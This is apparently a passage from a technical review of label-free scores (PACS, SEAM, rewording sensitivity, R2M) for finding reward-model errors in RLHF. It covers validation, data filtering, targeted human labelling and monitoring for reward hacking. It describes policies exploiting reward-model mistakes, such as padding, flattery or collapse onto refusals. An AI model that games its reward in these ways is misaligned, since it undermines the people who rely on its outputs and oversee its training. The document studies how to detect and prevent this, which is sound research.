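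Liu and colleagues' results do allow a rough check at the level of whole policies. For each of 14 policies on each task, they report an average gold reward and an average PACS. On helpfulness, policies with lower PACS nearly always had higher gold rewards, and the rank correlation works out at −0.87. On safety, the rank correlation between PACS and the gold model's harm score is only 0.03, so PACS gave almost no indication of which policies were safer. They write that they computed PACS between each trained policy and the gold reward model, so the strong correlation on helpfulness comes partly from comparing the gold model with itself. Even a perfect correlation across policies wouldn't show that PACS finds the individual answers on which a reward model is wrong.

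The recheck by Huang and colleagues is closer to what we need because they used GPT-4 to check individual pairs, but they had no human raters either.

### Sensitivity to rewording

The closest human evidence concerns a different label-free score. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing among a policy's candidate answers while avoiding those that people are likely to disagree about. Asking several people about every candidate would be too expensive, so the method estimates their disagreement from how much the reward model's scores change with rewording.

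A language model rewrites an answer several times (eight by default), keeping its facts, numbers and meaning the same and its length within 10% of the original. The reward model scores every version, and the standard deviation of these rewards is the sensitivity score. A reward model that judged only content would give all the versions nearly the same reward.

The researchers compared this score with the standard deviation of five independent ratings of the original answer, each on a scale from 0 to 10. In one of their examples, a model was asked how to transpose a product of two matrices and gave a correct but long-winded answer. The raters gave it 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6, a standard deviation of 1.87. A shorter correct answer received 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7, a standard deviation of 0.55.

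| Comparison between sensitivity and rater spread | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation | 0.65 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.70) |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0.31 |
| Spearman correlation, controlling for average reward and length | 0.41 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.45) |
| Prompts in the top fifth on both measures | 64 of 100 (20 expected by chance) |

These results all point to a real association, but its strength is uncertain. A Spearman correlation of 0.65 normally goes with a Kendall correlation of about 0.47, not 0.31, although many ties among the human ratings could explain part of the difference. A plot of the same data gives a Spearman correlation of 0.674 instead of 0.65. The drop to 0.41 is more informative because it suggests much of the association comes from reward and length, both available without any rewriting.

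The last row also gives error rates for using the score to find the fifth of prompts with the most rater disagreement. Of the 100 prompts the score flags, 36 are false positives, and it misses 36 of the 100 prompts on which raters disagree most.

One false positive is a riddle that asks what position you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. The answer was correct and the raters agreed, but rewording it changed the reward a lot. One false negative is a probability question where the answer stopped before the final number. The raters disagreed about how good it was, but the reward stayed steady because every rewrite was just as incomplete.

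These examples are useful for describing how the score can fail, but their numbers are unreliable. The paper lists the riddle's sensitivity as 1.195 in one place and 3.195 in another. It also gives the riddle a human standard deviation of 0.033, which five whole-number ratings can't produce, because the smallest possible nonzero value is 0.45. Some of the listed false positives have lower sensitivity than some of the false negatives.

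The raters were probably people, because the paper's protocol specifies five human annotators per item and describes their training. Elsewhere, though, the paper refers to "independent judge ratings", which could also mean ratings by model graders.

More importantly, the study tests whether the score predicts disagreement among raters, but a reward model can be wrong even when all the raters agree. An auditor might count the riddle as a success rather than a false positive, because a reward that depends on headings and bullet points is a fault whether or not people disagree about the answer. We can therefore learn little from the correlation of 0.65 about how well sensitivity to rewording would predict a reward model's disagreement with people.

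The choice of rewrites limits what the score can detect. If a reward model overrates flattery and every rewrite keeps the flattery, the reward won't change. Zou and colleagues therefore tried rewrites that remove flattery, excess length and rigid formatting. On a set of prompts chosen to expose such faults, the Spearman correlation with rater spread rose from 0.46 for ordinary rewrites to 0.54. An equal mix of both kinds reached 0.57 on those prompts and 0.67 overall.

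### Reward margins and ensembles as baselines

The simplest alternative to these scores is the reward margin, the gap between the rewards for two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a half-point margin implies about a 38% chance that the reward model ranks the pair wrongly, and a three-point margin implies about 5%. If those probabilities are accurate, developers can find doubtful pairs by looking for small margins, and the policy's likelihoods may add nothing.

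*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) checked such probabilities against human comparisons of summaries. It sorted predictions into ten groups by the reward model's confidence and measured how often each group was right. Accuracy closely matched confidence, at least for a model with 417 million parameters trained on the full dataset of about 93,000 comparisons. That makes the margin a strong baseline on familiar data. It may do worse on answers from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model through reinforcement learning, because the reward model can give those answers larger margins than their quality justifies.

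An ensemble is an alternative that takes more compute. Gleave and Irving made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a different random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of the human comparisons. The variance of their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. A small margin can reflect either epistemic uncertainty or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the model has because people disagree with each other.

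The ensemble's variance only weakly predicted its errors. To measure those errors precisely, the researchers replaced people with a reward model trained on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The Spearman correlation between variance and error was at most 0.36. Larger ensembles and larger models did only modestly better, and using the variance to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random.

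Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too alike because they came from one pretrained model, and PACS can have the same problem. Their 2022 experiments used small models, so a modern ensemble with varied base models is worth testing.

The margin and PACS tend to flag different pairs. A small margin marks pairs where the reward model has low confidence in its ranking, while the largest conflicts with the policy tend to involve large margins. A conflict score could therefore be useful even if it is a worse predictor overall, provided it finds high-confidence mistakes that the margin misses. To test this, researchers could take only pairs with a margin of at least two points, where a well-calibrated reward model would be wrong at most 12% of the time, and check whether the reward model disagrees with human raters more often as PACS rises.

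### A validation protocol

The test should use pairs of answers that the current policy wrote to the same prompt. The outcome for each pair is whether people and the reward model prefer different answers. M_+ already applies to pairs. PACS can be adapted to give each pair its own score instead of a mean over the whole prompt. That score is the higher-reward answer's standardised lead in reward minus its standardised lead in log-probability.

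SEAM gives one score per prompt, so a single rated pair per prompt is a noisy test of it. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mismatched pair has a higher score than a randomly chosen matched one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the true mismatch rate is 20% on half the prompts and 60% on the rest, and a score separates the two groups perfectly. Its AUROC would still be only 0.71, because many pairs from the 60% group match and some from the 20% group don't. Rating several pairs per prompt gives a better estimate of each prompt's mismatch rate.

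Researchers should sample pairs from the whole range of scores, for example by taking equal numbers from each tenth of the ranking. If they check only high-scoring pairs, they can't tell whether mismatches are rarer elsewhere or how many the score misses, including errors that the policy and reward model share.

The human protocol in *DARC* is a good template for the ratings. Raters follow a written guide with examples and practise on a shared set of items. They see the answers in random order and don't know which system wrote each one. About a tenth of the items are checks with a known or obvious answer, and the researchers replace the work of raters who repeatedly fail them. To judge mismatch, raters should compare pairs, with ties allowed, and shouldn't see the rewards or the label-free scores.

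Every pair needs more than one rating because rater errors make a good score look worse. If each rater is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%. Suppose the reward model is right on 64% of pairs and a score has a true AUROC of 0.70 for finding the reward model's errors. The measured AUROC would be 0.63 with one rating per pair and 0.67 with three.

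Collecting more ratings doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. The hired labellers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues strongly favoured summaries that copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspect that some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Any reward model trained on those judgments would learn the same preference, and more ratings from the same people would seem to confirm it. It is safer to recruit raters who didn't label the reward model's training data and to have experts check a small sample in depth.

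Contested pairs can also inflate a score's AUROC. Suppose raters split evenly on half of the pairs, and on the other half they all agree and the reward model is wrong 20% of the time. On the contested half, the reward model will mismatch a randomly chosen rater 50% of the time, whichever response it prefers. A score that only detected contested pairs would then have an AUROC of about 0.66, even though it contained no information about the reward model's mistakes. Researchers should therefore also report results for the pairs on which nearly all raters agree. This check is especially important for sensitivity to rewording, which Zou and colleagues designed to find contested answers.

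Along with the AUROC, the report should give the precision among the top-scored items, which is the share of, say, the top tenth that are real mismatches. A developer who has time to review only those items needs this figure. The report should compare it with the overall mismatch rate. If 40% of all pairs are mismatches, a precision of 45% means the score saves reviewers very little work.

The comparison should control for length separately, because PACS with total log-probabilities largely measures length, and both reward models and people may respond to it. One way is to fit a logistic regression that predicts mismatch from the label-free score, length difference, reward margin and ensemble variance, and check whether the score still improves the prediction. A simpler way is to repeat the analysis on pairs of similar length. A study should also report separate AUROCs for the margin, ensemble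 variance and length difference on the same pairs, so that readers can see what the new score adds.

The sample-size estimates are based on an assumed mismatch rate of 40% of pairs, an AUROC of 0.60 for the score and 55% precision in its top tenth. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a sample spread evenly over the ranking, with one pair per prompt. The last column is based on three ratings per pair at five minutes each, the time per comparison that Gleave and Irving use in their cost estimate.

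| Pairs | Error in AUROC | Error in precision (top tenth) | Rating time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | ±0.07 | ±18 points | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±10 points | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | ±0.02 | ±6 points | 750 hours |

Three hundred pairs would be barely enough to show that the score is better than chance, and too few to learn much about the top tenth. Lu and colleagues already had 1,000 pairs, which would be enough to measure both reasonably well.

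A developer who only wants to test whether the top tenth has a higher mismatch rate than the rest needs fewer pairs. About 170 from each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 55% and 40% at the 5% significance level. Collecting three ratings per pair takes about 85 hours. If the true rates are 45% and 40%, the same test needs about 1,500 pairs from each group, and a score that weak would hardly be worth the effort.

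A check against human raters applies only to the policy that wrote the answers, and reinforcement learning changes that policy. Ziegler and colleagues collected new human labels throughout training to deal with this. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original policy's outputs. A score that works on the base policy's answers therefore needs at least a smaller second test on answers from late in training, where undetected reward-model errors are likely to do the most damage.

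## Using the score to filter data, add training data or choose what people label

After ranking prompts by disagreement, a developer can drop the highest-scoring ones from reinforcement learning, build extra training data around them, or pay people to judge the answers. If the score flags a prompt by mistake, filtering loses a usable prompt and labelling wastes some rating time, but adding training data can teach the reward model something false.

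### When better models stopped giving better results

Lu and colleagues first tested whether better starting models produce a better final policy. They built ten policies from Llama 2 7B, one with no fine-tuning and nine fine-tuned on between 50 and 10,000 examples. They also built ten reward models, one with a random output layer and nine trained on between 50 and 100,000 StackExchange preference pairs. They ran PPO on every combination of policy and reward model, then had GPT-4 grade the resulting policies' answers to StackExchange questions on a ten-point scale.

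At first, better policies and better reward models both led to higher grades after PPO. Beyond a certain quality, the grades levelled off even though the starting models were still improving by their own measures. Lu and colleagues call this saturation and attribute it to the reward model's poor judgment of the policy's answers, which led them to measure the reward model's mismatch with human judgments.

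Another possible explanation is that the runs were too short for a slightly better reward model to make a visible difference. Each run lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 32, or about 6,400 answers. The best evidence for their explanation is that grades rose significantly when they removed the prompts on which the reward model and the raters disagreed.

### Dropping the worst prompts

In their main filtering test, Lu and colleagues removed the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM scores and reran PPO with the five best policies and reward models, the range where saturation had set in. They report a 4.5% improvement. If that is a relative gain, it is about a quarter of a point for a policy graded around 5.5. The GPT version of SEAM worked best, followed by Contrast, then Adv. With the GPT filter, grades also kept rising somewhat as the starting models improved, so saturation was weaker.

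Removing a random 20% made no significant difference, so the gain doesn't come from having less data. Random removal was unlikely to matter much, because a run of 6,400 answers uses at most 6,400 prompts, and any dataset of 8,000 or more prompts still has that many after losing 20%.

With the best policy and reward model, the researchers also tried removing 10% to 80% of the prompts. Performance peaked at around 40%. They still used 20% in the main experiments, which is to their credit, because reporting only the best of several settings would have exaggerated the gain. The peak is close to the human mismatch rate, but this is probably a coincidence, since that rate is a share of answer pairs, not prompts. The best share will differ between datasets, and SEAM can't identify it because its scores are only relative. A developer would have to try several shares and compare each with removing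 the same number of prompts at random.

The lists of flagged prompts overlap by 64 to 72% between model pairs, so a developer could score the prompts once with early versions of the models and reuse most of the list with newer versions. About a third of the flagged prompts would differ, which is tolerable if the only consequence is losing some usable prompts.

Filtering suits a developer who has plenty of prompts and no budget for labels, but it doesn't repair the reward model. If the reward model overrates a confident tone, removing the prompts where this is most obvious still leaves thousands of others from which the policy can learn to adopt that tone. Filtering can also leave the policy with little training on a subject users will ask about, such as medication, so it helps to check what the flagged prompts have in common before deleting them.

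PACS is a poor basis for this kind of filter because a high score often means the reward model is correcting the policy, as in the example about grooming trafficking victims. Dropping such prompts would remove those corrections.

### GPT-4 as author and grader

Some of the lead that the GPT version of SEAM has over the other two versions, Contrast and Adv, may come from using GPT-4 both to write the wrong answers for the filter and to grade the final policies. In the GPT version, a prompt gets a bad score if the reward model prefers answers that GPT-4 deliberately made inaccurate, irrelevant or ungrammatical. The grading instructions also ask GPT-4 to consider accuracy and relevance, along with helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail. The filter therefore keeps prompts on which the reward model's preferences match GPT-4's judgments of quality, and those judgments also determine the final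 grades.

Shared style can't account for the whole benefit of filtering, since the Contrast and Adv versions also helped and neither score uses GPT-4. It might even work against the GPT version. People wrote the reference answers and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model that gives higher scores to GPT-4's prose will make many errors, and the filter will remove the prompts where it makes the most. If GPT-4 gives higher grades to its own style, that would lower the filtered policy's grade.

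The published results don't show which effect is larger. People, or a model from another family, could compare a few hundred answers from the filtered and unfiltered policies without knowing which is which. Lu and colleagues had already recruited suitable raters for the mismatch study.

### Adding training data where the models are weak

In their second use of SEAM, Lu and colleagues kept the flagged prompts and trained both models further on similar data. For each prompt in the lowest 20%, they used the contrast method to make five new examples for the policy's training set and five new preference pairs for the reward model's. They then ran PPO as before.

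They compared this with applying the same procedure to a random 20% of prompts and to all prompts. SEAM-guided selection did better than random selection and about as well as augmenting everything. In the abstract, they report a 4% gain over "standard augmentation methods", which must mean random selection if full augmentation gave comparable results.

Matching full augmentation is the more useful result because, with 10,000 prompts, the targeted version needs 10,000 new examples for each model and the full version needs 50,000. The new examples come from the prompts used later in reinforcement learning, which might help whichever prompts were chosen, but the random comparison also controls for this. The experiment augmented the policy and the reward model together, so it doesn't show which of them benefited. GPT-4 was again the grader.

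The main danger is that SEAM flags a prompt only because a borrowed answer is as good as the reference. Filtering would lose that one prompt, but augmentation would add up to five preference pairs that may repeat the mistake and train the reward model on a distinction that doesn't exist. Reading a sample of the new pairs before training on them would help catch such mistakes.

A fall in the SEAM score after data augmentation is weak evidence of success if the score and the new data both use the contrast method, because the reward model has then been trained on the same kind of examples that the score uses to test it. Improvement on the policy's own answers, as judged by people, is better evidence. Augmentation makes most sense when reference answers are reliable, examples can correct the weakness, and the developer has the resources to retrain both models.

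### Sending conflicts to people

Liu and colleagues use PACS to decide which answers people should label. Their algorithm is called Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS). It needs a policy, a reward model, a set of prompts and a labelling budget, and it works as follows:

1. Sample N answers to each prompt from the policy.
2. Compute the rank correlation between reward and log-probability, and keep the prompt only if the correlation is below a threshold τ.
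3. Compute the PACS of each answer to the remaining prompts. If the mean exceeds a second threshold, δ, add the prompt and all N answers to the conflict set.
4. If the conflict set is larger than the remaining budget, keep the answers from the prompts with the highest mean PACS.
5. Have people judge the selected answers, and deduct the cost from the budget.
6. Fine-tune the reward model on the new judgments, and then train the policy with the improved reward model on the full set of prompts.
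7. Repeat with the new policy and reward model until the budget runs out, no prompt passes both thresholds, or the procedure reaches a set number of rounds.

People therefore see every answer to a selected prompt, including those with little conflict. This is sensible because the reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A full ranking of eight answers gives 28 comparisons. The budget is measured in answers, so 8,000 answers cover 1,000 prompts.

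The stopping rule is less convincing because conflicts can disappear simply because the policy has learned the reward model's mistakes. The new policy also becomes the base policy for the next round. If the KL penalty uses it as the reference, each round can take the policy further from the original one without a larger penalty. It would be safer to stop when people rarely disagree with the reward model on a fresh random sample.

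### The Pythia experiments

Liu and colleagues tested SHF-CAS on safety, using PKU-SafeRLHF, and on helpfulness, using the helpful part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used Pythia models of the sizes given earlier for both tasks. The safety models were trained on mostly different categories of harm. Each helpfulness model was trained on 30% of the dataset, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

The experiments used eight answers per prompt, one round and no budget limit. The labels came from a gold reward model or GPT-4o, and the gold reward model also produced the final scores below. For comparison, the researchers trained policies with PPO alone and with RSO, a method that selects sampled answers using the original reward model. They also applied the same procedure to randomly chosen answers, using as many as SHF-CAS selected at each threshold.

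| Task and PACS threshold | Labels from | Random selection | SHF-CAS | Advantage of SHF-CAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, 1.4 | Gold model | 2.27 | 1.59 | 0.68 |
| Safety, 1.5 | Gold model | 2.29 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| Safety, 1.6 | Gold model | −0.64 | −2.90 | 2.26 |
| Safety, 1.4 | GPT-4o | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Safety, 1.5 | GPT-4o | 1.89 | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| Safety, 1.6 | GPT-4o | −1.46 | −3.53 | 2.07 |
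| Helpfulness, 1.0 | Gold model | 0.22 | 2.33 | 2.11 |
| Helpfulness, 1.2 | Gold model | 0.51 | 2.31 | 1.80 |
| Helpfulness, 1.5 | Gold model | 1.03 | 3.36 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness, 1.0 | GPT-4o | 0.24 | 2.35 | 2.11 |
| Helpfulness, 1.2 | GPT-4o | 0.56 | 2.18 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, 1.5 | GPT-4o | 1.06 | 3.31 | 2.25 |

Lower scores are better for safety and higher scores for helpfulness. The two scales come from different reward models, so the sizes of the advantages aren't comparable between tasks. PPO alone scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness, and RSO scored 2.84 and −1.02.

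SHF-CAS beat random selection in all twelve comparisons. The GPT-4o rows are more persuasive because their labels don't come from the model that gives the final score. The advantage is about the same size in those rows, so it doesn't depend on the policy learning the gold model's quirks from its labels.

Comparing SHF-CAS with PPO alone would exaggerate the benefit of targeting, since PPO alone gets no new labels. At the lowest safety threshold with gold-model labels, labeling randomly chosen examples improves on PPO by 1.65 points, and targeting adds another 0.68. On helpfulness, the corresponding figures are 2.54 and 2.11. More labels alone account for over half the improvement in both cases.

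### What the threshold trend shows

Liu and colleagues also report that performance improves consistently as the PACS threshold rises, even though fewer answers pass it, and they take this as evidence that targeting works. With gold-model labels, however, performance hardly changes between the first two thresholds on either task, and the large gain comes at the highest threshold.

On safety, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 improves SHF-CAS by 4.50 points, but it also improves random selection by 2.93. Random selection doesn't use PACS, so the threshold affects it only by reducing the number of labels, which wouldn't normally be expected to make the policy much safer. Perhaps less fine-tuning preserves more of what the reward model had already learned, or results vary a lot from run to run. Either way, the evidence for targeting is the gap between the two methods at the same threshold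 rather than the improvement from raising it.

The gap is a fair test only if the random selection keeps all eight answers to a prompt together. A thousand prompts with eight ranked answers each give 28,000 comparisons. Drawing 8,000 answers one at a time from the answers to 73,900 prompts, roughly the size of the safety training set, would give only a few hundred pairs that share a prompt. Anyone repeating the experiment should match the number of comparisons as well as the number of answers.

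In the safety runs, the mean PACS of 0.0003 and rank correlation of 0.0019 mentioned earlier were reported for the SHF-CAS policy trained at a threshold of 1.4 with gold-model labels. These two figures don't fit the published formula if the answers vary. According to the paper, the rank correlation also falls slightly as the threshold rises, but the reported values for SHF-CAS with gold-model labels rise from 0.0019 to 0.32 and then 0.34.

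If the cause is that the policy has collapsed onto a single answer, the safety results need rechecking, because a policy that always refused could get a good gold safety score while being useless. Counting distinct answers and measuring helpfulness on ordinary questions would show whether this happened.

### How hard is random selection to beat?

Other research gives mixed support for targeted labelling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers and a judge labels pairs of them. The method selected prompts where the policy's answers had low average log-probability, a sign of uncertainty, and then selected pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. This improved win rate little or not at all compared with choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as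 long.

The targeted method helped in some fragile runs. When a Gemma 2B policy was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because only some runs collapsed. With targeted selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models. Oh and colleagues found policies that won over 90% of comparisons according to a weak judge but lost more than 10 points on the benchmarks, so gold reward alone is not enough to show that a selection method works.

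These results don't refute SHF-CAS. Oh and colleagues tested one selection method on models with at most 7 billion parameters. That method measured the policy's uncertainty and implicit rewards, not the policy's conflict with a separate reward model. Still, Liu and colleagues used older and weaker models than most of those in the online DPO study, and part of the SHF-CAS advantage may come from avoiding collapse.

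Random selection may do well because the answers come from the current policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. A common approach is to request comparisons of the behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. In a simple navigation task, this often selected behaviour that the current policy no longer showed, so the feedback did little to improve the policy. Choosing at random from the robot's most recent behaviour worked better. In locomotion tasks, performance fell when the researchers took 20% or 50% of the queries from the robot's whole history instead.

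The lesson from those experiments probably applies to writing answers too, although robot control is a very different task and the feedback came from a scripted judge with access to the true reward. It favours PACS over SEAM for choosing what to label, because PACS starts from the policy's own answers. Those answers go out of date as training proceeds, so several small rounds of labelling should be better than one large one. *PILAF*, by Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), goes further by changing how the answers for labelling are generated, so that learning from the labels helps improve the policy.

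Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) also report a positive result for targeting in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. They collected the answers a policy wrote during PPO and kept the half on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. From these they kept the half with the most influence on the policy, estimated from the gradients used to update it. GPT-4 rated the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and the researchers retrained the reward models on these ratings before training a new policy.

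A larger reward model, based on Llama 2 13B, scored the results. With reward models based on Gemma 2B, targeted selection averaged 0.83 on helpfulness and 0.80 on harmlessness, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 for a random quarter of the data. With Gemma 7B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.88, compared with 0.79 and 0.71. Dropping either of the two selection steps made the results worse. The second step needs a validation set of answers that people preferred, so the method still depends on human labels, and calculating gradients for so many answers takes a lot of compute.

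Sun and colleagues in effect look for cases where the reward model is unsure and the uncertainty matters for the policy, which is close to the idea behind SEAM's original definition. Gleave and Irving used only the ensemble's disagreement and found it no better than random selection. Combining uncertainty with its relevance to the policy may explain the different results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

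Targeting helps more when the reward model's errors are concentrated in the flagged prompts. If the model is wrong on 10% of prompts overall and 40% of flagged ones, labelling a flagged prompt is four times as likely to reveal an error as labelling a random one. If the rates are 40% and 50%, it is only 1.25 times as likely. The safety experiment favoured targeting because Liu and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the reward model's training. The helpfulness experiment had no such division by topic, yet SHF-CAS did well there too, and the reason is unclear. PACS with total log-probabilities mostly reflects length, so selecting prompts by the correlation between reward and answer length would be a useful extra baseline.

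### Drop hard prompts or have them labelled?

SEAM's filter removes suspect prompts, whereas SHF-CAS collects human feedback on them. Research on difficult preference data offers some support for each approach, although it defines difficulty differently and applies DPO to pairs that are already labeled.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping difficult preference pairs. They trained models on half of a preference dataset and measured the DPO loss on the other half, treating pairs with a high loss as difficult. The order of difficulty was similar across models and training runs. Training on the most difficult pairs made results worse for all four models tested, on two datasets. A method that included keeping only the easier half of one dataset, UltraFeedback, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO.

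Gao and colleagues tested whether mislabelling caused the decline by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. This did not prevent the decline, so they conclude that mislabelling isn't the main cause. The result makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, for example, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. People who judged each pair separately might still find and correct such errors.

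Gao and colleagues think the hardest pairs are beyond the model's ability. In their tests with Qwen 2.5, the share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If they are right, more labels won't help, and it is reasonable to drop these pairs until a larger model is available.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, show that a developer can sometimes keep such data by changing how the model learns from it. They call a pair difficult when a language model gave its two answers similar ratings. Training with DPO worked less well on these pairs than on easy ones, possibly because training on two similar answers can lower the probability of both. So they used DPO on the easy pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the better answer from each difficult pair. In UltraFeedback, 7,387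 pairs were difficult, about 12% of the dataset. The combination did better than DPO alone on three benchmarks judged by language models.

Imitating the better answer works only if that answer is good enough to imitate. It is also a remedy for close calls, and PACS can flag conflicts that are not close. For example, the reward model may strongly prefer an answer that the policy seldom writes. The developer then needs to know which model is right, and can't find out by dropping the prompt or imitating the higher-reward answer.

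Labelling a small sample can help with the choice. Suppose a score flags 2,000 prompts. Judging one pair of answers for each prompt, with three ratings of five minutes each, would take 500 hours. Judging a random 100 of the flagged prompts would take 25 hours and give a rough idea of what is wrong with the rest. No study has tested the following rules as a whole, but they fit the evidence above.

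| What raters find in the sample | Likely problem | Reasonable action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They usually agree with the reward model | False alarms, or a reward model that is correcting the policy | Keep the prompts |
| They agree with one another but not with the reward model | Reward-model error | Label more of these prompts and retrain the reward model |
| They often disagree with one another | Contested or very similar answers | Drop the prompts or give them less weight |
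| Both answers are usually bad | The policy lacks the ability | Add good reference answers, or set the prompts aside |

The prompts in the second row are the most worth paying people to label, especially when mistakes could be dangerous. If there is no money for labels, dropping those prompts at least stops the policy from training directly on the errors found in the sample. Developers should keep the dropped prompts, because they may become useful with a better reward model or a larger policy.

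## Using the score to detect reward hacking during training

Developers are unlikely to detect reward hacking by watching for a rise in PACS during training. Training on the reward tends to lower PACS whether or not the reward is right, as in the earlier example with four answers.

### Why training removes the disagreement

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The base policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 2. At the KL-penalised optimum, the odds of B are exp(2/β) times its odds under the base policy. In the last two rows of the table, A's true quality is 0 and B's is either 2, matching its reward, or −2.

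| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| A's lead over B in log-probability | 2.20 | 0.20 | −1.80 |
| PACS, using the current policy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PACS, using the base policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average reward | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.72 |
| Average true quality if B deserves 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.72 |
| Average true quality if B deserves −2 | −0.20 | −0.90 | −1.72 |

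At β = 1, A is only slightly more likely than B. PACS doesn't show how much A's lead has shrunk, because standardising two unequal numbers always gives 1 and −1, so with two answers the score can only be 2 or 0. It drops to 0 once β is below about 0.91, where B becomes the more likely answer. At β = 0.5, the policy writes B 86% of the time and PACS shows no conflict. If the reward model was wrong about B, this is when the policy does the most harm.

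The same thing happens with more answers. Let ρ₀ be the correlation between reward and the base policy's log-probability over a fixed set of answers, and let k be the standard deviation of r/β divided by the standard deviation of the base log-probabilities. At the optimum, the correlation between reward and the trained policy's log-probability is

$$\rho = \frac{\rho_0 + k}{\sqrt{1+2\rho_0 k+k^2}}$$

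The correlation equals ρ₀ when k is 0 and rises towards 1 as β shrinks. If ρ₀ is −0.5, the correlation is 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.94 at k = 3. The mean squared PACS, which is 2(1 − ρ), falls from 3 at k = 0 to 1 at k = 1 and 0.11 at k = 3. The formula does not depend on whether the rewards are correct.

The score may fall unevenly because real training runs stop before reaching the optimum, and because a developer who samples new answers at each checkpoint measures a different set each time.

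### Comparing with a frozen reference

To fix this problem, the developer samples answers from the current policy but computes their likelihoods with a frozen copy of the base policy. In the example, B's PACS stays at 2 while its share of the policy's output rises from 10% to 86%, and that rise is the signal of reward hacking the developer looks for.

The means and standard deviations have to stay fixed as well. For an answer y, a suitable score is

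$$c(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\ell_{\mathrm{base}}(x,y)-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where ℓ_base is the length-normalised log-likelihood under the base policy, and the means and standard deviations come from the base policy's own answers to that prompt. There is no absolute value, so a high score always means an answer with a high reward that the base policy would seldom write.

Suppose the base policy's answers have an average reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an average log-likelihood of −1.0 per token with a standard deviation of 0.2. Halfway through training, the policy writes an answer with a reward of 2 and a base log-likelihood of −1.6 per token. The reward is 2 standard deviations above the base average and the log-likelihood is 3 below, so the score is 2 + 3 = 5. If the developer instead standardised each new batch using its own mean and standard deviation,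 the average score would be zero at every checkpoint, however far the policy had moved.

Rising reward on high-scoring answers is only a warning of reward hacking, because the same thing happens when the reward model usefully corrects the policy. For example, if the base policy readily gives advice on grooming trafficking victims, refusals start out rare and highly rewarded, and successful training makes them common. Padding can become common in the same way. Tan and colleagues also found a negative correlation between reward and pre-RLHF log-probability in large collections of a trained model's answers, which suggests that this score will rise in most successful runs.

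People therefore have to look at some of the answers. For example, raters can compare high-scoring answers from the current policy with ordinary answers from the base policy and choose which they prefer. If the reward model scores the new answer two points higher, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. If they choose it in only 60 of 100 pairs, the shortfall of 28 percentage points is far larger than the sampling error of about 10, and the reward model is overrating something about the new answers.

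A second reward model, trained on different comparisons, can help researchers decide when to run this check. Useful correction should raise the rewards from both models, but if the policy is exploiting one model's quirks, mainly that model's reward should rise. Comparing the two rewards won't reveal errors that both models share. Liu and colleagues proposed PACS for choosing what people label, not for monitoring a run, so it is unclear how well the frozen version works in practice.

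### Updating the reward model during training (R2M)

A different response to a shifting policy is to let the reward model change with it. R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, does this without new labels. It tries to prevent reward hacking and doesn't flag suspect answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and R2M stores the hidden states from the policy's last layer.
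2. The reward model forms its own internal summary of each answer. A small attention module uses that summary to extract information from the policy's hidden states, and a scoring layer turns the result into a reward.
3. The policy trains on these rewards.
4. R2M takes the updated policy's hidden states for the same answers and retrains the attention module and the scoring layer, leaving the rest of the reward model frozen. In each group of answers, it treats the one with the highest reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.

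Early in training, the reward depends almost entirely on the reward model's original summary, and the weight on the policy's hidden states grows over time. The retraining loss is 70% Bradley-Terry loss and 30% a term that spreads out the rewards within a group. The second term is included because answers become more alike during training.

The researchers chose hidden states because these states seem to carry information about preferences. In the policy's deeper layers, two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels.

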